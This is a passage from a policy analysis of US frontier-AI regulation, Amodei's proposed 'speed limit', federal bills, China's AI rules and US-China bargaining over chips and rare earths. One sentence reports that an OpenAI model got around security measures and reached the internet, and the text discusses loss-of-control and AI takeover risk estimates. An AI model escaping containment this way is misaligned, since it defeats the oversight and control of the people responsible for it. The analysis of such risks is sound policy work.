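David Sacks called Amodei's November plan an obvious case of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules that serve its own interests instead of the public's. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of testing and audits, but that the rules would not work for the many small, specialised models that businesses are adopting. In September he had already suggested that the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, which had drawn attention to the issue, was "orchestrated", as Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.

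Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic has a financial motive for wanting regulation, because unless its revenue keeps accelerating, it cannot afford to lose its place in a market with very few sellers. Some people who want strict regulation share this suspicion of the company's motives. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is wrong to reject regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

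The usual reply is that small companies would be exempt. A compliance cost of $20 million a year would take a fifth of the revenue of a company that earned $100 million, but the state laws put their main duties on companies with at least $500 million in revenue, and Amodei's plan is limited to the frontier. A business that adapts someone else's model for its own use would not be training a frontier model. The proposed wait would also burden the leaders most, including Anthropic, because a company that is catching up can use AI to improve its models without advancing the frontier.

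One drawback of exempting small developers is that, as VandeHei and Allen point out, safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that users can download and strip of their safeguards. An exemption based on cost also does not answer every form of the objection. An agency that blocked all models above some level of capability could protect the companies that had already reached it. A challenger that planned to overtake them would need permission from officials who had learned most of what they knew from the incumbents.

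Whether a rule is good does not depend on Anthropic's motives. Lawmakers can reduce the risk of regulatory capture by choosing evaluators who do not depend on the large companies for work, publishing the reasons for each decision and letting challengers appeal. Amodei himself asks for a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions.

### Federal bills and the dispute over state law

Congress has not passed a law on frontier development. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government when they trained models using more than 10²⁶ operations and to share safety test results, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. Under an order Trump signed in June 2026, developers can choose whether to share models with the government before release.

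Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have produced the most detailed proposals. They published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The table draws on Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. The 72-hour deadline comes from *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill.

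| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Outside checks | Every six months for large developers | Annual audits for large developers, continuing assessment for very large ones |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation per day | $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order |
| Emergency power to stop a model | None | Covers development, release and internal use |
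| State laws | No state rules specifically on model development for three years | No new state duties on transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risks |

The FRONTIER Act would close the gap in the state incident rules by requiring developers to report a loss of control even if it harmed nobody. Developers that have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years would count as "very large" and would have to give a licensed evaluator access to their records at any time. An evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary.

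The secretary could then suspend work on the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the secretary could renew the final order only after making a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. This would be the first federal power aimed at stopping a frontier training run. But it would cover only emergencies, so the government could not use it to slow a whole industry that was advancing too fast but had produced no imminent danger.

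The revenue thresholds would also exclude a laboratory that raised billions of dollars and trained a frontier model but sold nothing. It would escape the audits under the FRONTIER Act and the main duties under the state laws, though the secretary could still issue an emergency order against it.

A 2025 Senate bill by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme before releasing advanced models. It comes closer to requiring approval before release than either of the House proposals.

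Much of the argument in Congress is about whether a federal law should override, or pre-empt, state laws. Developers prefer one set of rules to fifty. Opponents of pre-emption fear that Congress would replace the state laws with weaker ones or with nothing. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, but an order cannot repeal them, and states have continued to legislate.

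Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that critics of the June draft objected that it would turn a minimum set by the states into a maximum set by Congress. Amodei wants the federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with it. For three years, the June draft would stop states from imposing their own speed limits on training. The FRONTIER Act's summary lists only transparency, audits and incident reports, so a state speed limit might survive under that bill.

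Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take control in January 2027. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the present Congress ends, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, promised comprehensive AI legislation, and Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) predicts many bills on AI systems and data centres. Democrats disagree on what these bills should contain. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split between members who wanted to compromise with Republicans and others who wanted sweeping rules.

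A strict law will need more than a majority in both houses of Congress, because most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful that Republicans would cooperate, because voters had shown they were unhappy about AI. Members of both parties have already sponsored a bill that combines audits with some limit on state rules, so a law of that kind looks more likely than a speed limit on AI development.

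### China's rules

China has regulated AI services since 2022, when companies had to start registering recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion. The most important regulation for frontier developers is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. Under Article 17, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Officials interpret this broadly enough to include most public chatbots. The Measures require a filing rather than a licence, but in practice companies wait for regulators to finish testing before they launch.

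A national standard lists 31 risks to test for, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination, commercial violations and privacy. The developer prepares at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse. A model could pass these tests and still be able to break into computer networks or help design its successor.

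Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies and research institutes that do not offer their models to the public in mainland China. DeepSeek or Alibaba can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally without the assessment. Other binding rules require labels on AI-generated content. The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for more AI research and better risk monitoring but sets no limit on compute or capability.

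Rules on research ethics from 2023 come closest to regulating development itself. They require an ethics review of some research before it starts, and a second review by outside experts for certain sensitive projects, including work on algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and on highly autonomous decision systems used where they could endanger safety or health. Officials could use this procedure to examine a frontier training run, but the rules were not written for that purpose and contain no test for recursive self-improvement.

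None of these texts limits how fast Chinese companies may develop frontier models. The government could still slow them quickly without a new AI law, because it has so much informal power over companies. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group's $34 billion share sale two days before trading was due to begin. But foreigners would find an unpublished order harder to verify than a statute.

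### How far a law reaches abroad

A government can regulate a foreign developer that wants something from its territory. The EU relies mainly on access to its market. The AI Act applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose model there, wherever the company is based, and a provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. China also uses access to its market. Under Article 20 of the Interim Measures, regulators can have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese rules.

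The US government has more control over frontier developers than any other government, because most of the leading ones are based in the United States. It can inspect their offices, fine them and prosecute their executives, even if they train a model in a data centre abroad. The FRONTIER Act would also cover developers "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which would include a Chinese company that sold American customers access to its model. If that company ignored an order, the government could do little more than cut off its American business.

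Open models weaken governments' control over the market. Once Moonshot publishes a model's weights, people in Europe or America can run copies on their own computers. A government could order websites to stop hosting the weights, but copies would still circulate, and the developer would already have trained the model.

Governments can exert some control over training itself by requiring data-centre operators to identify their customers, report large training runs or refuse to host them. The Commerce Department proposed such reporting rules for American cloud companies in January 2024, and the remote-access rule of November 2026 already covers foreign data centres through their supply of chips. A developer can avoid these requirements by using its own chips or renting from an operator outside American influence.

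American and European law would not apply to a Chinese laboratory that trained a model on Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia, kept the weights secret and served only Chinese customers. Only the Chinese government could make the laboratory slow down, and current Chinese law would allow it to train the model.

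## Would a speed limit at home hand the lead to a rival?

An American law could slow every laboratory in the United States without slowing any in China. Opponents of a speed limit therefore argue that the country would be giving away its lead. Their objection has three premises:

1. China will keep going at full speed whatever the United States does.
2. The American lead is so short that even a modest slowdown would use it up.
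3. Losing the lead would be worse than the dangers of moving fast.

If all three are true, neither country should restrain itself first.

President Trump believes a speed limit at home would hand the lead to a rival. Two days after several chief executives called for a slowdown in September, he said that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He also did not want to lose the American edge to China (PBS News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). David Sacks had warned in June that overregulation could make the United States lose a lead of six to nine months (Moriarty, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, 2026).

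Some advocates of pacing accept much of the objection. Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk that the argument that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself was "absolutely correct". Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026) reports that he said in December he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable freeze that included China. Yet the 60-to-90-day wait he wants in law would bind American developers whatever China does. Whether he can consistently hold both positions depends on how much of the lead the wait would give up.

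### Would China keep going?

China's first reaction gave little hope that it would slow down too. Hsiao reports in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (2026) that Chinese state media called the September proposal an American containment strategy, while Trump called it a conspiracy that benefited China. AI Futures Project thinks China might still follow an American example, because its government also wants AI development to be safe. That is possible, but China has not promised to do so, and an American government could not plan on it.

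China might also slow down without choosing to, because its developers learn much from American models and methods. AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. These figures imply that without new American work to copy, Chinese developers would move at between a third and two-thirds of their present speed.

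The estimate is rough and comes from a group that favours pacing. But people who mainly want to extend the American lead also think copying matters a lot. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said in July that the lead was six to nine months and could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation, according to Seth's *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (2026).

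How much a speed limit would slow copying depends on what it delays. A waiting period delays a model's use in AI research but not its release, so it would slow copying only indirectly, by delaying later models. AI Futures Project expects that under such a rule the public would probably get new models before the developers' own researchers could use them for AI research. A Chinese company with a disguised account could then use an American model to improve its own systems before the model's maker was allowed to do the same. Such accounts are hard to keep out. Chhabra said that Anthropic was closing accounts that facilitated distillation "on the order of millions of accounts per week".

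### What a waiting period would cost

The recent record suggests a lead of six to ten months, and most other estimates fall within or near that range. In August, the Institute for Progress (IFP) put it at about eight months. The table shows how much progress the leading developer would lose in a year, relative to its normal speed, if it released three generations of models and had to wait after each one.

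| Wait after each generation | If all research stopped during the wait | If research continued with the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 6 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 60 days | 6 months | 2 months |
| 90 days | 9 months | 3 months |

The middle column shows the days of waiting (for example, 3 × 90 = 270 days, or nine months). If a 90-day wait really caused that much delay and China kept its speed, the lead would be gone in 8 to 13 months, and the objection would be right.

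But these are upper bounds. Researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so they lose only the extra speed that the new one would have provided:

progress lost = waiting time × (1 − research speed with the old model / research speed with the new one)

The last column uses the example from the previous section, in which a new model raises the speed of research from twice its unaided speed to three times. Researchers therefore lose a third of the waiting time. At that rate, a lead of six to ten months would last two to three years under a 90-day wait, even if China did not slow down.

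A speed limit would set developers back more if each generation were a bigger improvement, so the setback is largest when AI is accelerating most. If a new model made research three times as fast as its predecessor did, developers would lose two-thirds of the waiting time, or six months a year with a 90-day wait.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the total delay using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. A wait of 60 to 90 days that began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These figures are medians of very wide ranges, but all are shorter than the lead. In the same model, Anthropic's six-week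 postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low.

As long as the wait is shorter than the lead, American researchers would still have better tools than Chinese researchers. With a lead of six to ten months and a wait of two to three, the models they could use for research would be three to eight months ahead of China's best. AI Futures Project has also suggested a wait of perhaps nine months, which would remove nearly all of that advantage.

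### Would falling behind be worse than going too fast?

People who dismiss the dangers of AI see only drawbacks in a slowdown. Trump called the risks a "hoax", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), and Sacks said the fears were becoming "a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. But someone can take the dangers seriously and still think a Chinese lead would be worse. In a policy paper about 2028, Anthropic hopes that democracies will have a commanding lead by then and avoid a neck-and-neck race with the Chinese Communist Party. The paper argues that a government could deploy a model's new military abilities within weeks.

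*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a post by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding in the ChinAI newsletter, disputes that timing. Ding studied more than ten earlier technologies with many uses, such as electricity, and found that they took a long time to spread through economies and armed forces. If AI follows the same pattern, a country whose best model is a few months behind will not lose a war because of it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* adds that countries compete in compute and applications as well as models, and that the United States has about ten times as much compute as China. The United States could therefore fall behind in models for a while and still have the means to recover.

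Ding's evidence is most convincing for abilities that require an army to buy equipment and retrain people. It is less convincing for hacking, because a model that can break into networks needs little besides computers. The evidence also comes from technologies that could not improve themselves. If recursive self-improvement turned a lead of a few months into a permanent one, falling behind briefly could be decisive. The third premise is therefore strongest for people who expect AI to become overwhelmingly powerful very soon.

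### Why racing may defeat its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, addresses people with that expectation. It starts from two assumptions that could justify a race: superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that, on these assumptions, a race is extremely dangerous even for the country in the lead.

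A growing lead could make the leader less secure by raising the risk of war. If the first country to build superintelligence could disarm all the others, a rival that saw it nearing success would have reason to attack or sabotage it first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which draws on Katzke and Futerman's work, warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war.

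The leader in the race could also lose control of its own system. Even if the United States won and kept control, the race would threaten the liberal democracy the country had wanted to protect. Officials or executives with such a system would depend much less on the cooperation of soldiers, workers and voters, who can now refuse to support anyone who abuses power.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt described at the beginning, and that cooperation is achievable. Their argument gives both countries a good reason to prefer mutual restraint, but a weaker reason for one to stop alone if it expects the other to race. It is also less persuasive to people who want an ordinary economic or military advantage and do not expect any system to be decisive. But if both countries would prefer to hold back, a limited and reversible slowdown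 is easier to justify than a full stop. It could show the other side that restraint is possible, and the country that slowed down would lose little if the other side ignored it.

### Can a longer lead pay for caution?

Amodei proposes to reconcile caution with competition by lengthening the US lead and using part of it for safety. He told ChinaTalk that with export controls, the United States might get two years ahead and spend six months making its systems safe, but added that the plan might not work. Roussel and colleagues provide some theoretical support, since the states in their model are most inclined to race when they are nearly level.

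IFP thinks a lead of more than two years is possible in the best case. It estimates that tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines could increase the American advantage in compute from about 10 times to well over 100 times, adding "several months" to the lead. The American AI industry, which has an interest in measures against distillation, estimates that they could add about seven more. Starting from a lead of eight months, those seven would bring the total to 15, so tighter controls would have to add at least nine more to reach two years. A lead of about a year and a half seems a more reasonable hope.

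Export controls can still be tightened. The White House has asserted that Moonshot trained Kimi K3, the best Chinese model at the time, on advanced Nvidia chips it rented in Thailand. The remote-access rule that took effect in November was meant to stop that kind of rental.

A longer national lead does not by itself make any company more careful. The leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so if the company in front spent eight months on safety, another American company would overtake it. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's caution depends on its distance from the second-strongest team. That team is American, so restrictions on China do not increase the distance. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who thinks a slowdown is impossible, made the same point to Scientific American: "I'm not even talking China—Elon Musk would never slow down."

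The companies' behaviour mostly supports this reply. American developers have been ahead of Chinese ones for years, and frontier capabilities have kept rising quickly. Constantin reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model the day before Anthropic announced its delay. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), pressure from investors and competitors kept Anthropic's own wait to 14 days.

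There are exceptions. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got around security measures and reached the internet, and that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively. But these delays lasted only weeks or a few months, and each company decided on its own delay.

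A law that binds every American developer would remove the fear of being overtaken at home. The companies could then use some of the country's lead over foreign rivals without changing their own ranking. Export controls complement such a law because they can lengthen that lead, while the law can make companies use part of it for safety work.

### Stolen weights

All these estimates assume that a Chinese developer has to train its own model to catch up. It would not have to if it obtained a stolen copy of a leading model's weights. IFP thinks that well-resourced government hackers can already steal weights and that AI companies cannot stop them. A model able to automate AI research would be an especially attractive target because the thief could use it to develop further models.

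If theft is that easy, racing ahead may mainly give thieves a better model to steal. If American companies are eight months ahead and a Chinese agency copies their best model, the lead in models disappears at once, however fast the companies were moving. AI Futures Project therefore argues that slowing capability development while rapidly improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead once AI surpasses people.

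The victim of a theft would keep some advantages. With a tenth of the compute, China could run fewer copies of the stolen model and do fewer experiments with it. The victim would also have its researchers and its knowledge of how it trained the model. But China might need only a few copies to attack computer networks.

Better security takes money as well as time. IFP cites estimates by RAND, a research organisation, that a highly secure data centre for running models would cost $37 million to $50 million as a small demonstration and $277 million to $345 million at a larger scale. The larger version would cost less than half a percent of what Anthropic raised in its share sale, although protecting the much bigger data centres used for training would cost more. Anthropic is using its delay partly to improve security. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal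 systems and keeps its most sensitive models on restricted computers, according to Parekh.

### When one country can afford to slow down

The United States' current lead is large enough for a short waiting period but not a long pause. If the country followed Amodei's example and used only a quarter of its lead for safety, it would have about six to ten weeks. That would cover a 14-day wait for more than three years, or a 90-day wait for six to ten months, according to the estimates in the last column of the table. A complete halt would use up that time in six to ten weeks if China kept its present speed.

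Even a speed limit that gives up little of the American lead is workable only under three conditions. It has to bind all the leading American developers, or the careful ones will lose ground to the others. The companies have to protect their weights and make distillation harder, so that a rival cannot take the capabilities they are waiting to use. Export controls have to keep the lead from shrinking for other reasons.

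The government also needs to know how fast China is advancing and be able to lift the limit quickly. A waiting period can be lifted quickly because the new model already exists, so researchers could start using it the same day. A company that has postponed a training run needs months to make up for it. Measuring China's progress is harder, since published scores don't cover models that Chinese companies keep to themselves. If officials underestimated those models, they could lose the lead without noticing.

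Estimates differ on how much the extra time would reduce the risk. In an illustrative calculation, AI Futures Project assumes a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover at full speed, and thinks careful domestic regulation could reduce it to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland replies that making them that small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, and would probably require an agreement with China.

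## What bargaining power does each party hold?

China would have to take part in any slowdown much longer than the American lead. The terms it would accept depend partly on what each country can withhold from the other. A threat gives more bargaining power if carrying it out would hurt the other side for a long time and do little harm to the country that made it. The United States and China can both make strong threats, but American chip controls require help from allied countries, and American companies disagree about what their government should want.

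### What the United States can withhold

Compute is the United States' strongest source of bargaining power. Chinese developers cannot yet replace Nvidia's chips, and Huawei will probably be short of memory until about 2028. The United States can cut off access to rented chips soonest. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports a forecast that the Institute for Progress made before the United States restricted remote access in November. It projected that data centres abroad would provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 percent. Strict enforcement could therefore deprive Chinese companies of up to two-fifths of the advanced compute they were expected to have.

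Using export controls is expensive. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* reports that 54 percent of chip and information technology companies in a March 2026 survey said licensing delays had lost them business. Each use also encourages China to find substitutes. When the United States stopped exports of chip-design software to China for a few weeks in 2025, the Chinese government moved funding to domestic software companies and did not reverse this after the ban ended.

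The United States' other sources of leverage are weaker. OpenAI and Anthropic already refuse to serve customers in China, so a threat to withhold the leading models is mostly a threat to detect more disguised accounts. Tariffs hurt Chinese exporters, but American importers pay them, and China has become less dependent on American buyers. In October 2025, Trump threatened to raise tariffs on Chinese goods by 100 percentage points, but he dropped the idea within weeks.

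### What China can withhold

China's strongest lever is rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Manufacturers use several of them to make the powerful magnets in electric cars, missiles and data-centre equipment. In 2024 China mined 60 percent of the rare earths used in magnets, refined 91 percent and made 94 percent of the magnets, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). If China fully enforced the export controls it announced in October 2025, $6.5 trillion a year of production in other countries would be at risk. That is the value of all the goods that depend on these materials, so a partial or short restriction would cost much less.

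Chinese limits on rare earth exports take effect quickly, and China would keep this leverage for a long time. When it restricted these exports in April 2025, some manufacturers had only about a week's supply of magnets, and carmakers in several countries cut production. The IEA expects existing mines and factories outside China, including their planned expansions, to supply about half of the mined rare earths, a quarter of the refined rare earths and less than a fifth of the magnets that countries outside China will need in 2035. Trump promised in November 2025 to end American dependence within 18 months, but *A Decade of Dependence* (JBizNews, 2026) cites a Bloomberg analysis that estimates it will take about ten years.

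Buyers can weaken the threat of an export ban before they have their own factories. The IEA estimates that countries outside China could stockpile a year's worth of the imports at risk for a net operating cost of about $200 million. With that stockpile, a ban would take a year to cause the damage it now causes in weeks. Japan, which faced Chinese restrictions in 2010, has since cut its demand for rare earths by 30 percent.

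China loses future customers whenever it restricts rare-earth exports. By 2026 the Trump administration had committed more than $7.3 billion to rare-earth mines, refineries and magnet factories, according to CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*. The administration also guaranteed one American producer a minimum price for ten years, so that cheap Chinese exports could not drive the company out of business.

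Other Chinese factories give the government leverage too. In October 2025, China blocked exports from the Chinese plants of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, after the Dutch government took control of the firm. Nexperia's chips are simple and cheap, but carmakers could not build cars without them. China can also refuse to buy American soybeans and aircraft, which matters to a president with voters in farming states, or it can offer to buy them as a reward. In November 2026, shortly after China extended a pause on some mineral controls, a Chinese airline ordered 50 Boeing jets.

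Energy and open models are harder to use as threats. China has abundant electricity but cannot withhold it from American data centres. Chinese developers could stop publishing model weights, but foreign users would keep the copies they have. Both assets mainly improve China's position if there is no deal. Cheap power lets Chinese companies run less efficient chips, and open models give other countries an alternative if the United States cuts off access to American ones.

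### How a US restriction was bargained away in 2025

The dispute began in April 2025, when Trump announced very high tariffs. China then started requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths and of magnets containing them. In May the US Commerce Department issued guidance on Huawei's AI chips, and China stopped exporting rare earths altogether, according to CSIS. The United States then restricted chip-design software and ethane, a raw material for plastics. In a trade deal in June, China agreed to license rare earths. The United States agreed to lift the new restrictions and allow sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, even though it had justified restricting the chip on security grounds.

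On 29 September the United States announced the Affiliates Rule. Until then, the Entity List had restricted only the companies it named, so a listed company could buy American technology through a subsidiary. The new rule extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. Caixin (2025) estimated that the rule affected 20,000 Chinese companies.

Ten days later, China adopted a similar method in *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), which applied to goods made abroad, like the American foreign direct product rule. From December, foreign companies would have needed a Chinese permit to export certain magnets and parts containing them if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the item's value. For example, a German company selling a $1,000 motor part to an American customer would have needed a permit if the magnet inside contained $1 of Chinese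 dysprosium. The ministry would have refused most permits for military users, companies on its control lists, and subsidiaries at least half owned by those companies. It would have decided case by case on materials for advanced chips and for AI research with potential military uses.

Negotiators worked out a truce in Kuala Lumpur, and Trump and Xi confirmed it in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. MOFCOM presented the main terms as an exchange in which the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule and China suspended its October controls, each for a year. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), the United States also cut tariffs by 10 percentage points, and China promised to buy at least 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year until 2028 and to end its investigations of American chip companies.

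Both sides kept their older controls, including China's April licensing system and the US limits on advanced chips. But a pause on new measures may favour China. Chris McGuire, a former US official, told Bloomberg (*Trump Touts Rare-Earth Win in Talks Showing Xi’s Strong Hand*, 2025) that American controls are narrower and need frequent updates to stay effective. He called the deal "a dangerous precedent" because the United States had never before rolled back its controls in response to such pressure. CSIS found in 2026 that the United States had effectively stopped taking new export control actions affecting China.

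American buyers gained less from the truce than they might have expected. *Divide and Rule?* (Evenett 2026) compares Chinese customs data for the six months after the truce with the same months in the four previous years. China exported more magnets to the world than in any of those years, but its exports to the United States were 9 percent below their average for those years. Evenett suggests this may have been delayed punishment for the trade war, though weaker American demand could also explain it. Yttrium, which protects jet engines from heat, had become especially scarce even before the truce. CSIS reports that the United States received 17 tons from China between April and December 2025, compared with 333 tons in the eight months before the April controls.

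The truce did not permanently stop the United States from adding chip controls. In November 2026 it issued the remote-access rule days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. MOFCOM threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). China makes 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, which chipmakers need. The ministry could have retaliated simply by letting its pause on restricting gallium, germanium and antimony expire on 27 November. Instead, it extended the pause three days before that date. Chinese analysts told The Straits Times that the government was waiting to see how strictly the United States would enforce the rule. Xi also wants stable relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027.

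Both countries must soon decide again whether to keep their controls suspended. China has extended its suspension of the October controls until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The United States has suspended the Affiliates Rule until the same date, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026).

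### The countries whose help the United States needs

If the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea stopped cooperating with the controls, China could get around much of the American system. Their cooperation is only partly voluntary. CSIS notes that the United States claimed authority over ASML's machines until the Dutch government adopted comparable controls.

These governments could slow the United States down by refusing to tighten their rules or by letting engineers service machines already in China. But they would risk American penalties, and Taiwan, Japan and South Korea also depend on American military protection. Taiwan therefore has the least freedom to use its bargaining power, even though it has the most important factories. It also has reason to worry that the United States will trade away its interests. In 2025, a contributor to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* counted Trump's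 decision not to approve a $400 million arms package for Taiwan as one of his concessions to China.

Cooperating with the United States is expensive too. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, and Samsung and SK Hynix have large memory factories there. China can also retaliate against an American ally at less risk than against the United States. In January 2026 it restricted exports to Japan of goods with military uses. CSIS cites data showing that rare-earth shipments to Japan fell 78 percent in the first two months. But Evenett looked at metals and magnets over a longer period and found no sign of a cut-off. Magnet exports to Japan were 50 percent above their four-year average. Even if the disruption was short, it reminded Japanese companies what they could lose.

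Allies have less reason to accept lost sales from export controls if the United States might trade the controls away. A Dutch minister who asks ASML to give up Chinese sales for security reasons will find the request harder to defend if Washington later drops the same restriction in exchange for soybean purchases.

### What the Gulf states offer

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia can offer money, electricity and sites for data centres. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the Emirates are building a data-centre campus with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. American developers value the electricity because they often wait years for new power connections at home.

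The Gulf states need American chips for their data centres. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to each of two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, subject to security conditions. G42 had already sold its Chinese investments and removed Huawei equipment to secure a partnership with Microsoft. The Gulf states could turn to Chinese suppliers if the United States refused them chips, but Huawei cannot meet demand even in China. So the United States has the stronger position for now, and it could ask these countries to host only data centres that comply with a pacing agreement.

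Gulf investment also matters less to a company that can sell shares to the public, as Anthropic did in November. Saudi Arabia may gain a different kind of influence through rare earths. The US Defense Department plans to finance a 49 percent stake in a Saudi refinery that would reduce China's leverage if it reached a large scale.

### Anthropic, Nvidia and the American position

American companies have leverage over the US government. They know more than officials about what their models can do, they pay for most of the research, and they lobby. They could build more data centres abroad, although their chips would remain subject to American export law and their researchers might not want to move.

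Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China, while Anthropic wants tighter export controls. Industry groups representing the main AI companies and suppliers have lobbied against the chip bills in Congress, but Anthropic is a notable exception, according to Roll Call. Each company's public argument suits its business, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. Nvidia, which earns money from the sales, says exports keep foreign developers dependent on American technology. Anthropic says controls protect democracies and allow more time for safety, and they also hold back its Chinese competitors.

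Government policy has moved back and forth between these positions. Rhodium Group notes that Jensen Huang met Trump on 10 July 2025, and that four days later Nvidia announced it would resume applying for licences to sell H20s in China. The decision followed both the June trade talks and Nvidia's lobbying, and it is hard to say which mattered more. Trump refused to allow Blackwell sales that autumn, approved the H200 in December, and restricted remote access a year later.

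Trump administration officials are also divided over foreign chip sales, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), which reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room in early November 2026. The Treasury then helped write the remote-access rule, although the Commerce Department normally writes export controls. Days later Trump lobbied Nvidia to bring Huang back as chief executive. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, told The Straits Times that this was "a huge victory" for the Chinese because it showed that Trump believed in selling them technology.

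These disagreements give China more ways to influence American policy, because it can reward or punish an American company that wants the same policy China does. In 2025 Chinese regulators accused Nvidia of breaking antitrust law and told Chinese companies not to buy its chips. One ChinaFile contributor thought the Chinese government was probably trying to gain leverage over Huang because of his influence with Trump.

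### State power over companies in each country

The Chinese government has more direct power over its own developers. It can tell them which chips to buy, restrict their employees' travel and stop their deals. In 2026 Chinese regulators blocked Meta's purchase of the AI company Manus, even though its Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore.

The US government can also put heavy pressure on a developer, but the developer can challenge it in court. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge temporarily blocked the designation. A Chinese company has no comparable way to resist an order from the Communist Party's leaders.

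Chinese companies do not always do what the government wants. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips after trying Huawei's, and other companies have kept buying smuggled chips and renting foreign ones while the government promotes self-reliance. Officials may have tolerated this because it helped Chinese AI, so it does not prove that they would fail to enforce a limit on training. But because of this record, other countries would want evidence of enforcement as well as an official promise.

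### Whose promise would last?

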